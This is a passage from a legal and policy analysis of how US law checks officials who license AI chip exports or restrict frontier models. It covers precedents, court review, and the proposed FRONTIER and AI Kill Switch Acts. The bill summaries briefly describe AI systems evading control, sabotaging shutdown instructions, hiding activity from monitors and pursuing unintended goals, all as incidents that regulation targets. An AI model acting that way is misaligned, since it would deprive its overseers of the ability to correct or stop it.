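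The nuclear procedure also constrains a president only when he wants to approve an export that the NRC has refused. He needs no executive order or report to Congress to stop an export that the NRC would allow, because the NRC may not issue the license if the State Department withholds its favorable judgment. Applying the Tarapur rules to AI would have subjected the approval of H200 sales to a public test, but it would not have helped Anthropic in June.

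### Plan B and the health secretary

In December 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, to keep a restriction on Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive. The FDA had decided that the drug was safe to sell to women and girls of any age without a prescription. On December 7, Sebelius directed the agency to reject the manufacturer's application, so girls under 17 continued to need a prescription. *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Make 'Plan B' Available Over the Counter* (Gaffney, 2013) describes her as the first health secretary to reverse an FDA decision.

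Drug law had no procedure like the one for nuclear exports. Sebelius relied on her general authority to carry out the drug statute, and she did not have to meet a separate test, refer the matter to Congress or act by a deadline. The public learned of the override because she and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, chose to disclose it. Sebelius explained in a statement, reproduced in SCVNews' *HHS Secretary on Denial of Over-the-Counter Morning-After Pill for Girls Under 17* (2011), that the manufacturer's studies did not contain enough data on girls of all reproductive ages. Hamburg made the disagreement public the same day, according to Drug Store News' *FDA, parent agency HHS divided over emergency contraceptive prescription status* (2011).

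Five days after the override, the FDA rejected a citizen petition that asked for unrestricted sale of the older, two-pill version of Plan B and equivalent drugs. The agency presented this as its own decision, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2013) found that the secretary's reasoning had compelled the rejection, because the petition lacked the same data she had considered essential.

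Supporters of wider access had already gone to court, and on April 5, 2013, Judge Edward Korman ordered the FDA to grant the petition. "It is hardly clear that the Secretary had the power to issue the order," he wrote, as quoted in Jurist's *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy* (2013). He found that even if she had the power, she had used it arbitrarily. In an order on May 10, Korman (2013) restated his three grounds: her action was politically motivated, lacked scientific justification and went against the agency's precedent. The government dropped its appeal that summer after he accepted the FDA's plan to make Plan B One-Step available over the counter, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Orders FDA to Broaden Access to Emergency Contraception*.

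Korman's doubt about the secretary's power is the weakest part of the ruling to rely on, because he did not need to settle the question, no appeals court reviewed it, and the Supreme Court has since insisted on control by superiors in both *Arthrex* and *Slaughter*. The ruling is more useful for its requirement that a political superior who overrules an agency still have evidence that satisfies the statute. Carter could set aside the NRC's criteria because Congress had given him different ones, but Sebelius could rely only on the law on drug safety and effectiveness.

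Sebelius gave a scientific reason for her decision, though her defenders could reasonably argue that selling emergency contraception to very young girls raises moral questions that scientists have no special authority to answer. The judge could compare her reason with the FDA's findings because the agency had finished its work before she intervened. If she had privately told the FDA to keep studying the drug, a court would have had no agency finding to compare with her reason.

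The remedy was also slow, as Korman's first order came sixteen months after the override. An exporter could lose its customer well before then, and export law gives courts much less opportunity to intervene.

### CFIUS and the wind farms

Congress gave only the president the power to prohibit a foreign investment deal. CFIUS, a committee chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews a purchase for up to 45 days and can investigate for another 45. It may clear the deal or negotiate conditions. If it wants to stop the purchase permanently, it must refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision. The process takes up to 105 days, or 120 if the committee extends its investigation in extraordinary circumstances.

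To prohibit a purchase, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security, and must also find that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review those findings. The president seldom has to make them, because a buyer who learns that the committee will recommend a prohibition usually gives up, as the abandoned deals of 2025 suggest. In practice, therefore, the committee often holds the power to block a purchase.

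In 2012, Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects and remove its equipment. The government did not disclose its evidence to Ralls in either order.

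Ralls sued, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that the government had taken its property without due process. Before such a decision, the government had to give the company notice, access to the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it, but could keep classified material secret. The ruling established that a company can challenge the fairness of the procedure even when a statute makes the president's conclusion final. The court did not question whether the wind farms were a danger or cancel Obama's prohibition, and the parties settled in 2015.

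It is uncertain how much of this protection an exporter would get. Ralls already owned the projects, while a supplier asking to ship 5,000 H200s only hopes for permission. A company has a better argument if BIS revokes a license it already holds. Anthropic also had a better argument in June, because it was already selling access to its models when Lutnick's letter arrived. If the *Ralls* rule had applied, Lutnick would have had to show the company any unclassified evidence that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Anthropic could then have responded to the suspicion about a China-linked group.

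In a real emergency, notice before the decision would take too long, but courts sometimes accept a prompt hearing afterward instead.

### Features Congress could still use

The three systems give the president or secretary very different amounts of freedom.

| | Nuclear exports | Plan B | Foreign investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The NRC, if the State Department favors the export | The FDA | CFIUS, which can clear a deal but not permanently prohibit it |
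| Public reasons | Required from both the NRC and the president | Not specifically required for the override, though Sebelius gave some | The president announces the decision, but most of the evidence stays secret |
| Deadline for the override | None for the president; Congress then has 60 days of session | None | 15 days after CFIUS finishes |
| Who can undo it | Congress, now realistically only with two-thirds of each chamber | A court, if the evidence does not support it | A court can require a fair procedure but not reject the president's security finding |

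The president's power to remove officials does not threaten the CFIUS model, because the president makes the decision himself. Nor does it threaten the duty to give Ralls notice and unclassified evidence, which comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. But CFIUS offers little protection against a president who acts for a bad reason. Its most useful feature for chip licensing is the deadline, though companies often withdraw and refile their notices to give the committee more time.

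Most of the nuclear procedure could survive too. Congress does not have to allow exports of advanced chips, so it can attach conditions when it gives the president power to allow them. Those conditions could include a published refusal by the agency, a separate test for the president and a signed explanation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work. The parts that could not survive are Congress's power to reverse the result without risking a veto and the commissioners' protected terms.

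Losing those terms matters less when the president wants to approve a license. All five NRC commissioners opposed the Tarapur licenses, including one who missed the meeting. The commission needs three members present and acts by majority, so to get the licenses approved, a president would have had to fire three commissioners and get the Senate to confirm three replacements, or fire four and replace two. An executive order is much easier, so a legal override can protect an agency's members from being fired.

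An agency with one head lacks this advantage because a president can often name an acting replacement quickly, which is a reason to prefer a commission even after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote, so that a commission could not act without members of both parties. This would work only if the law based the threshold on total seats rather than sitting members. Otherwise, the president could fire the minority party's members and the rest could act alone.

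In licensing, a supermajority rule also favors whichever side benefits from inaction. If a chip export needs four votes out of five, a president will find it hard to force a sale, but two commissioners who want to please him can block one. Requiring four votes to refuse would protect exporters but would let doubtful shipments go ahead when the commissioners disagree.

The larger danger is that officials the president can fire will never issue the refusal that starts the public procedure. The FDA's rejection of the citizen petition shows how readily an agency can adopt a superior's view and present it as its own. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring licensing staff to file a signed recommendation before any political appointee sees the case, and anyone who changes the answer to add written reasons to the same file.

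Suppose the staff recommended refusing the Bangkok order because nobody had explained why the buyer shared a director and an address with a Chinese company. The president could still approve it the same day as part of a trade deal with Thailand. But he would have to sign an order explaining why the deal was worth the risk, and Congress would see from the file that the link to the Chinese company was still unexplained.

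## Courts and Congress as checks on denial

Accountability requires an official who decides licenses to give reasons, to face a body that can reverse the decision, and to bear consequences for a bad one. An official can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other two. A signed order would show Congress why the president approved the Bangkok sale, but it would not let anyone reverse the approval or penalize him if the chips later went to a Chinese company.

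The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must give reasons when it formally denies an export license, as far as secrecy allows, but it owes none to an exporter that is still waiting for a decision. A refused exporter can appeal only within BIS, which provides little independent review. Accountability for mistaken refusals depends mostly on Congress and the president, since an exporter that loses a sale to one can rarely get compensation.

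### Suing over a refused license

A company can challenge the denial of most kinds of federal permit in court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make decisions. The APA generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it. It also lets a court cancel a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law, or order an agency to stop delaying.

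Congress exempted almost everything done under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review and on public notice and comment. There are decent reasons for the exemption. Judges know little about Chinese procurement networks, and buyers would stock up if BIS had to announce a chip restriction months in advance. But the exemption also covers less urgent decisions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case review, came out directly as a final rule. Under BIS's November interim final rule, the Commerce Secretary can require licenses for more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Marco Rubio holds both posts,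 so consulting him alone would meet the requirement.

The exemption does the most harm to exporters that are waiting for an answer, because delay is even harder to challenge than denial. An exporter that has waited 300 days cannot use the APA to ask a judge to set a deadline. It could ask for mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty, but its best evidence of a duty is the 90-day limit, which comes from an executive order that creates no enforceable rights.

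An exporter accused of breaking the rules gets more procedural protection than one applying for a license. BIS must offer a formal hearing before it can impose a civil fine under ECRA.

An exporter can appeal internally to the under secretary, but the decision remains in force unless he grants a stay, and the appeal cannot be used to challenge a regulation. The appeal is an even weaker check on a secretary than on Kessler's own screening. If Anthropic had appealed the June 12 letter, Kessler, as under secretary, would have had to decide whether the secretary, his boss, was wrong.

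An exporter also has trouble finding out how BIS treated its competitors. ECRA keeps license applications and related records from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing them is in the national interest. This protects legitimate secrets, such as a supplier's customer list, but makes favoritism hard to prove. Congress has better access because the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can demand the records. The committee can then publish them if it decides secrecy would harm the national interest.

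Two kinds of claim remain open to an exporter. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, or that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave him, which lawyers call acting ultra vires. Ultra vires claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in football. In *Federal Express v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx, whose subsidiaries carry millions of packages a day, objected that Commerce could penalize it for carrying illegal exports even if it did not know what was in the packages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against FedEx, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2022 because Commerce had not plainly exceeded the statute. The same appeals court ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. Esquel argued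 that ECRA did not allow listings over human rights, but the judges found no clear prohibition.

Suppose BIS refuses the Bangkok order because it believes the buyer shares a director with a Chinese company, and the supplier can prove that the two directors are different people with the same name. The supplier would have a strong case under the APA, because the evidence no longer supports the refusal. It probably has none under ECRA, because BIS is still using its power to refuse licenses on security grounds even when an official gets a fact wrong.

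### Legion LegalTech's suit

The first legal challenge to the June order against Anthropic came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software in the United States and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, and named Lutnick among the defendants. It told the court that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously," according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction.

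Legion argued mainly that no statute authorized the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes the complaint as covering both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Under ECRA, the main question would have been whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model counts as an export.

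Another argument relied on the Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988. It stops the president from using IEEPA to block trade in information or "informational materials", such as books and films. A company could argue that a model's answers are informational. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on the amendment when he blocked part of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, so the argument isn't far-fetched. But the amendment limits only IEEPA, and Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA. Legion's argument would mainly have stopped the government from turning to IEEPA if ECRA failed.

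Legion also argued that a decision this important needed clear permission from Congress. Rasser considers this the most consequential of its claims.

No judge ruled on Legion's claims. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. Legion might have been able to continue, because a defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping the disputed conduct if it could easily resume that conduct, and Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. But Legion had its model back, and a small company has little reason to pay for a ruling that would mainly help others.

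Anthropic had suffered the most direct harm and could have brought a stronger case. But when its customer sued, Anthropic's spokesperson told reporters the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer that will soon need the same officials' cooperation on its next model may reasonably prefer to settle. The government can therefore use a disputed power several times before a court decides whether it exists. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried about this and asked what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI.

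### Major questions after the tariff decision

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch must point to clear authorization from Congress, not vague statutory language, when it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants, and in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling student debt.

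On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6-3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and the administration had argued that this power includes tariffs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* explains that Chief Justice Roberts applied the major questions doctrine and noted that the law does not mention tariffs or duties.

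But only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on the doctrine. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to reject the tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A company in Legion's position could therefore count on three justices to take the doctrine seriously in a foreign trade case, and would need an ordinary argument about ECRA's text to win a majority.

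The June 2026 order gives both sides some support. Rozenshtein describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and courts are suspicious when an agency claims a large new power under an old law. But the order covered two products from one company, and ECRA plainly allows the government to refuse exports for security reasons, whereas IEEPA never mentioned tariffs. I expect courts to decide such a case on the narrower question of whether access is an export.

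The doctrine would matter much more if Commerce claimed the power to license every hosted frontier model because each has some foreign users. That would amount to a national licensing system for AI, which Congress has never enacted. Mark and Scher think the doctrine means that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval of models. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that existing statutes can support parts of a licensing system but not a complete one.

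The tariff case also shows how long a company may wait for a court to rule. On June 17, 2025, the importers asked the justices to take the case quickly, according to the docket of the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump* (2025). The decision came eight months later. An importer that wins can seek a refund, but a court cannot bring back customers that a chip exporter lost while waiting.

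### Whether ECRA reaches rented computing power

The November 2026 rule on remote access is a better test of BIS's legal authority than the June order, because it is still in force and affects many companies.

BIS can argue from the text of ECRA, which defines an "in-country transfer" to include a change in the end use or end user of an item within a foreign country. When the Bangkok operator starts renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese company, the user changes even though the chips stay where they are. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, because a company barred from buying the chips should not be able to use large numbers of them over a network. This reasoning fits the purpose of the law well.

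The argument against BIS's authority over cloud computing is that the operator keeps the chips and sells only a service. ECRA lists certain activities by Americans that the government may restrict even when no controlled item moves, including support for weapons of mass destruction and for foreign military intelligence. Ordinary cloud computing is not on the list, which suggests that Congress did not intend BIS to control it. BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 also support this view.

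Before 2024, BIS would have had a considerable advantage in this dispute. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was new, but BIS's current view is recent and BIS has not held it consistently.

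But *Loper Bright* rests on the part of the APA that governs court review, and ECRA exempts BIS's actions from that part. A data center operator that sues BIS would probably have to bring an ultra vires claim. BIS could then win with any defensible reading of ECRA, and the definition of a transfer probably gives it one. The operator would do better as a criminal defendant, because a court must decide what the law prohibits before it can convict anyone. The operator might therefore have to break the rule and risk prison to get a judge's independent reading of ECRA.

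BIS's argument is stronger for new customers than for existing ones. An operator that takes on a Chinese customer next year changes who uses its chips. But the rule also requires an operator that already had the same customer on November 19 to obtain a license within 90 days, even though it has changed nothing. If a court struck down part of the rule, that requirement would be the most likely part.

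BIS's claims about the past raise a different legal question because BIS is interpreting its own regulation, not a statute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces those claims to an October 2023 rule that barred shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention rented computing power. Courts still sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own rule, but not when a new interpretation would unfairly surprise people. A company that rented out chips after reading BIS's written advice could make a good case that it was unfairly surprised.

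The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of these questions for future conduct by extending export jurisdiction to foreign remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, as Rozenshtein notes. According to WilmerHale, it has had some support in both parties, but it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first.

Opponents of the rule can cite the bill as evidence that Congress and BIS both thought the existing statute was too narrow. The evidence from BIS is awkward for the government, because the agency asked for a power it now claims it already had. The evidence from Congress is weaker, because legislators often vote to clarify a power that an agency may already have, and a bill that passed only one chamber does not show what the Congress of 2018 meant.

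### Models as speech

A constitutional claim is more promising because ECRA's exemption does not block it. The First Amendment argument starts with the old censorship rule that a government requiring permits for speech must limit the discretion of the officials who run the permit system.

In the leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the film would have passed. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, must decide within a short and specified time, and must ensure a prompt ruling from a court. Other cases require the law to give officials definite standards, so that they cannot refuse a permit because they dislike the speaker. The June order had no published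 standard, deadline or role for a judge, and would have failed every part of this test.

Courts have applied the same test to export licensing. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed an export license. As Mark and Scher recount, a district court agreed that the licensing system restrained his speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California also ruled for him. By then, Commerce handled encryption licenses under the EAR. The judges objected to three features that the system still has: the 90-day deadline no longer applied if an application went to the president, the internal appeal had no firm deadline, and an applicant could not get meaningful court review.

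Bernstein's victory is not a binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before that panel reached a decision. The opinion was also narrow. It protected source code that researchers use to exchange ideas, and Mark and Scher point out that the court did not extend that protection to object code, because object code instructs a machine instead of communicating with people.

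The argument therefore assumes that a model or its output is protected speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. They do not think a model has speech rights of its own. Courts may give developers less protection than that. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The government could also argue that it licenses what a model can do. For example, if Fable 5 writes a program that breaks into a hospital's network, the program's effect does not depend on anyone reading it.

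The speech argument seems strongest against a general ban on a model that people use to write essays, ask about politics and draft legal briefs, and weakest against a narrow restriction on working attack software. The June order imposed a general restriction to address a narrow danger, so a court might have accepted the government's concern and still rejected the order as too broad.

A system that makes developers prove their models are safe would face more difficulty in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such a system if it has good procedures, but under *Freedman* the government bears the burden of proof. Courts have relaxed that requirement for permit systems that do not depend on what anyone says, such as rules for booking a public park. A test of hacking ability might qualify for the same treatment, though a developer could argue that the testers judge a model by reading its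 answers. These protections do not help the supplier with 5,000 chips for Bangkok, because the First Amendment does not cover hardware.

### Retaliation and the Pentagon ruling

A company can also claim that officials punished it for its opinions. Anthropic made this claim in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk, and won on August 27, 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Judge Rita Lin called the designation unlawful retaliation. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She saw no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model.

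The government is expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case is still before a federal appeals court in Washington. The ruling concerned a different statute, so it does not decide whether the June export order was legal or prove that Lutnick had the same motive as the Pentagon.

Anthropic's case suggests that courts can sometimes control a senior officeholder better than they can control an agency. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic, which gave the company evidence of their motives. A licensing officer who disliked the company could delay its application and say nothing, though a more careful secretary could also keep quiet.

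### Arms sales and the AI OVERWATCH Act

The president must notify Congress of each large arms sale and then wait, usually for 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or another close ally. During that time, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which blocks the sale if it becomes law.

Joint resolutions of disapproval are a weak check on arms sales because *INS v. Chadha* requires Congress to give the president a chance to veto them. He will usually want to, because his own administration proposed the sale, and 34 senators can then save a sale that everyone else in Congress opposes. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 1986 it rejected a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but President Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for more than $8 billion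 in arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and he vetoed all three resolutions that Congress passed against the sales.

Informal pressure from Congress works better. The State Department normally shows a proposed arms sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before formally notifying Congress, and administrations have often changed or delayed a sale when one of those leaders objected. Reagan dropped the Stinger missiles from the Saudi package to win votes. But a president willing to annoy the committees can ignore their objections.

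The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sale method to chips. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, shortly after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Commerce would have to notify Congress before it licensed advanced chips for China and other adversaries, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a joint resolution against the license. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, but it has apparently not become law. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse on January 3 if it has not passed by then.

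The act probably would not have stopped the H200 sales, because President Trump had announced them himself and could have vetoed any resolution. A committee vote of 42 to 2 suggests that a two-thirds majority is possible in the House, but legislators find it easier to support a general procedure than to vote against their own president on a particular sale. Congress would still have learned from the act's notices, in time to object, that Tencent was about to receive permission for 150,000 chips, instead of finding out later from released records.

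The act gives an exporter or developer no way to reverse a denial, because it applies only when Commerce intends to approve something. Congress could check denials by changing what happens if it does not vote. For example, a statute could end any emergency restriction on a model after 60 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. The president would then need a majority in Congress to keep the restriction and could not use a veto to preserve it. A 60-day limit would not have helped Anthropic in June, however, because Lutnick's order lasted only 18 days.

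### Checks on an agency and on an officeholder

Most of these checks work differently depending on who made the decision.

| Check | Standing agency | Senior officeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | Useful if a superior who did not handle the case hears it | Nearly useless, because a subordinate would have to reverse a secretary, and nobody hears appeals from a president |
| APA review, if Congress restored it | A court could compare the decision with the staff's file | A court could review a secretary, but not a president |
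| Constitutional claims | Available, but motives may be hard to prove | Available, and easier to prove if the official has spoken publicly |
| Disapproval by Congress | Weak, because the president can veto it | Equally weak |
| Hearings | Staff can explain the evidence, but may not have made the choice | A secretary can explain the choice, but may not know the evidence; presidents almost never testify |
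| Punishment | Discipline, dismissal or a smaller budget | Dismissal or impeachment for a secretary; impeachment or an election for a president |

The secretary and the president differ in the second row because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. If Congress repealed ECRA's exemption, an exporter could challenge a refusal by BIS or Lutnick under the APA, but not one by the president. Anyone who wants more court review therefore has a reason to keep the final decision below the president.

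Congress has more ways to punish a senior officeholder, but it seldom uses them fully. The House has impeached only two cabinet secretaries, in 1876 and 2024, and the Senate convicted neither. Cutting a licensing agency's budget is a bad punishment because exporters would wait even longer for decisions. Hearings are more realistic. Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy, and a new Congress takes office in January. But a hearing cannot reverse a denial, and a witness can decline to discuss classified evidence in public.

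Congress could help exporters by restoring only a court's power to order an overdue decision, leaving most of ECRA's exemption in place. On day 91, the Bangkok supplier could then ask a judge to give BIS two weeks to approve or refuse the license. The judge would not need to see any intelligence or assess whether the buyer was a Chinese shell company. The same order could bind a secretary who was delaying the decision, although he could avoid it by sending the case to the president.

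## Proposed designs for frontier AI

On July 23, 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, House members introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give this power to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) to the secretary of homeland security. Rasser published his plan for a review agency the same day. The Center for American Progress and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have also called for a legal power to restrict dangerous models, with limits on how officials use it.

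Only Rasser would have the government review models routinely before release. The other proposals concern emergency orders, so a developer could normally release a model without permission. None of them changes how BIS licenses chips.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the AI Diffusion Rule. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone develop or release a weapon (including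 a cyberweapon), committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The word "imminent" limits the emergency power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which describes when the risk exists, not when the harm would occur. If there is a material chance today that a model will help someone build a weapon in five years, the risk is already present. A secretary could therefore use the emergency power even when there is plenty of time for an ordinary review.

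He could also issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The order needs only a "preliminary determination" and binds the developer as soon as he serves it. He must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time, he must explain why in writing. Four congressional committees receive the order within three days.

The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary must disclose the information used to make the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This improves on a presumption of denial, under which an exporter has to prove its own case. But the secretary can choose the hearing officer, and the bill does not define "adequate".

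A provisional order expires within 45 days. To extend the restriction, the secretary must make the full written finding, decide any hearing request and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal requires a new finding. If he fails to rule on a hearing request, he cannot issue a final order, and the restriction ends by day 45. At BIS, by contrast, a delay leaves the exporter without a license.

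Court review is the weakest part of the design. No court can block a provisional order, except on a claim that the emergency section or the secretary's authority under the act is unconstitutional. A claim that the secretary misused a valid power to punish one company might not qualify, so for up to 45 days a developer may have no recourse except to the secretary who issued the order. A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days and can cancel the order if it is arbitrary. ECRA gives exporters nothing comparable.

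Commerce would publish final orders but would not have to publish provisional ones. The bill requires a technical assessment before a finding, but only if the secretary has published relevant methods. The emergency section does not require him to publish any, so he could avoid the assessment by never doing so.

### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary appoints. The under secretary writes most of the rules and also licenses "independent verification organizations", private bodies that inspect developers. A developer must hire one if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

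The verifier gets unredacted access to the developer's records and systems and assesses how the developer handles catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The verifier reports to the under secretary and the developer at least every six months. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

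Developers hire and pay their own verifiers, so they might be tempted to choose lenient ones. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers have much less to fear from lawsuits, which the bill allows only for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

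The secretary could issue emergency orders well before developers had to hire verifiers. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would have to hire one within a year after the first suitable verifier got its license. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and Commerce licensed a suitable verifier on the day the rules were due, developers would not have to hire one until mid-2028.

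*Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the gap, since the bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model. But the bill doesn't specifically protect employees who make such reports, which is a serious omission because employees often learn about a failure before any verifier does.

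The under secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress will have to change the law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users or shut down their systems. The secretary of homeland security would order shutdowns through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from attack. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

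He could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident is also covered when an AI system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its activity from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

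Requiring an incident makes the power harder to abuse, because officials must point to something that has happened. But if a routine test showed that a model could design a dangerous virus, the secretary could not act until an incident occurred. Another official would have to use a different law to act sooner.

The order must be proportionate to the incident, and the bill directs the department to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The developer must also warn users about the order where practicable, which might give a hospital that relies on the model time to switch to a backup.

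The appeal process in the Kill Switch Act is much worse. A developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while he reconsiders. No answer within five days counts as a refusal. The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, so under these rules the company would have had to file its petition by Sunday evening. It could also have gone straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which the FRONTIER Act would not generally have allowed. But the bill sets no expiry date, no conditions for lifting an order and no burden of proof, so a restriction could last until the secretary withdrew it or a court canceled it.

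The definition of a covered company also appears badly drafted. A company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular model, Fable 5 would not have counted in June, because Anthropic released it that month and had earned nothing from it in 2025. A court might instead read the phrase to cover all of a company's large models. The department must update the definition by rule within 90 days, so it could probably fix this.

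### Rasser's agency and the calls for limits

Rasser wants a statutory agency, built around CAISI's staff, to review every frontier model for 30 days before release. He expects most of the review to run alongside tests that developers already conduct. That could work if the model is nearly finished, but developers often adjust safeguards until shortly before release. The agency would need a rule on which changes require another review.

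When someone reported a credible, acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check it. The agency could then order a temporary remedy while independent evaluators tested the claim, and would have to publish written findings within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have tested the model before release and would have to examine only one new claim.

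The remedies would depend on what the agency found:

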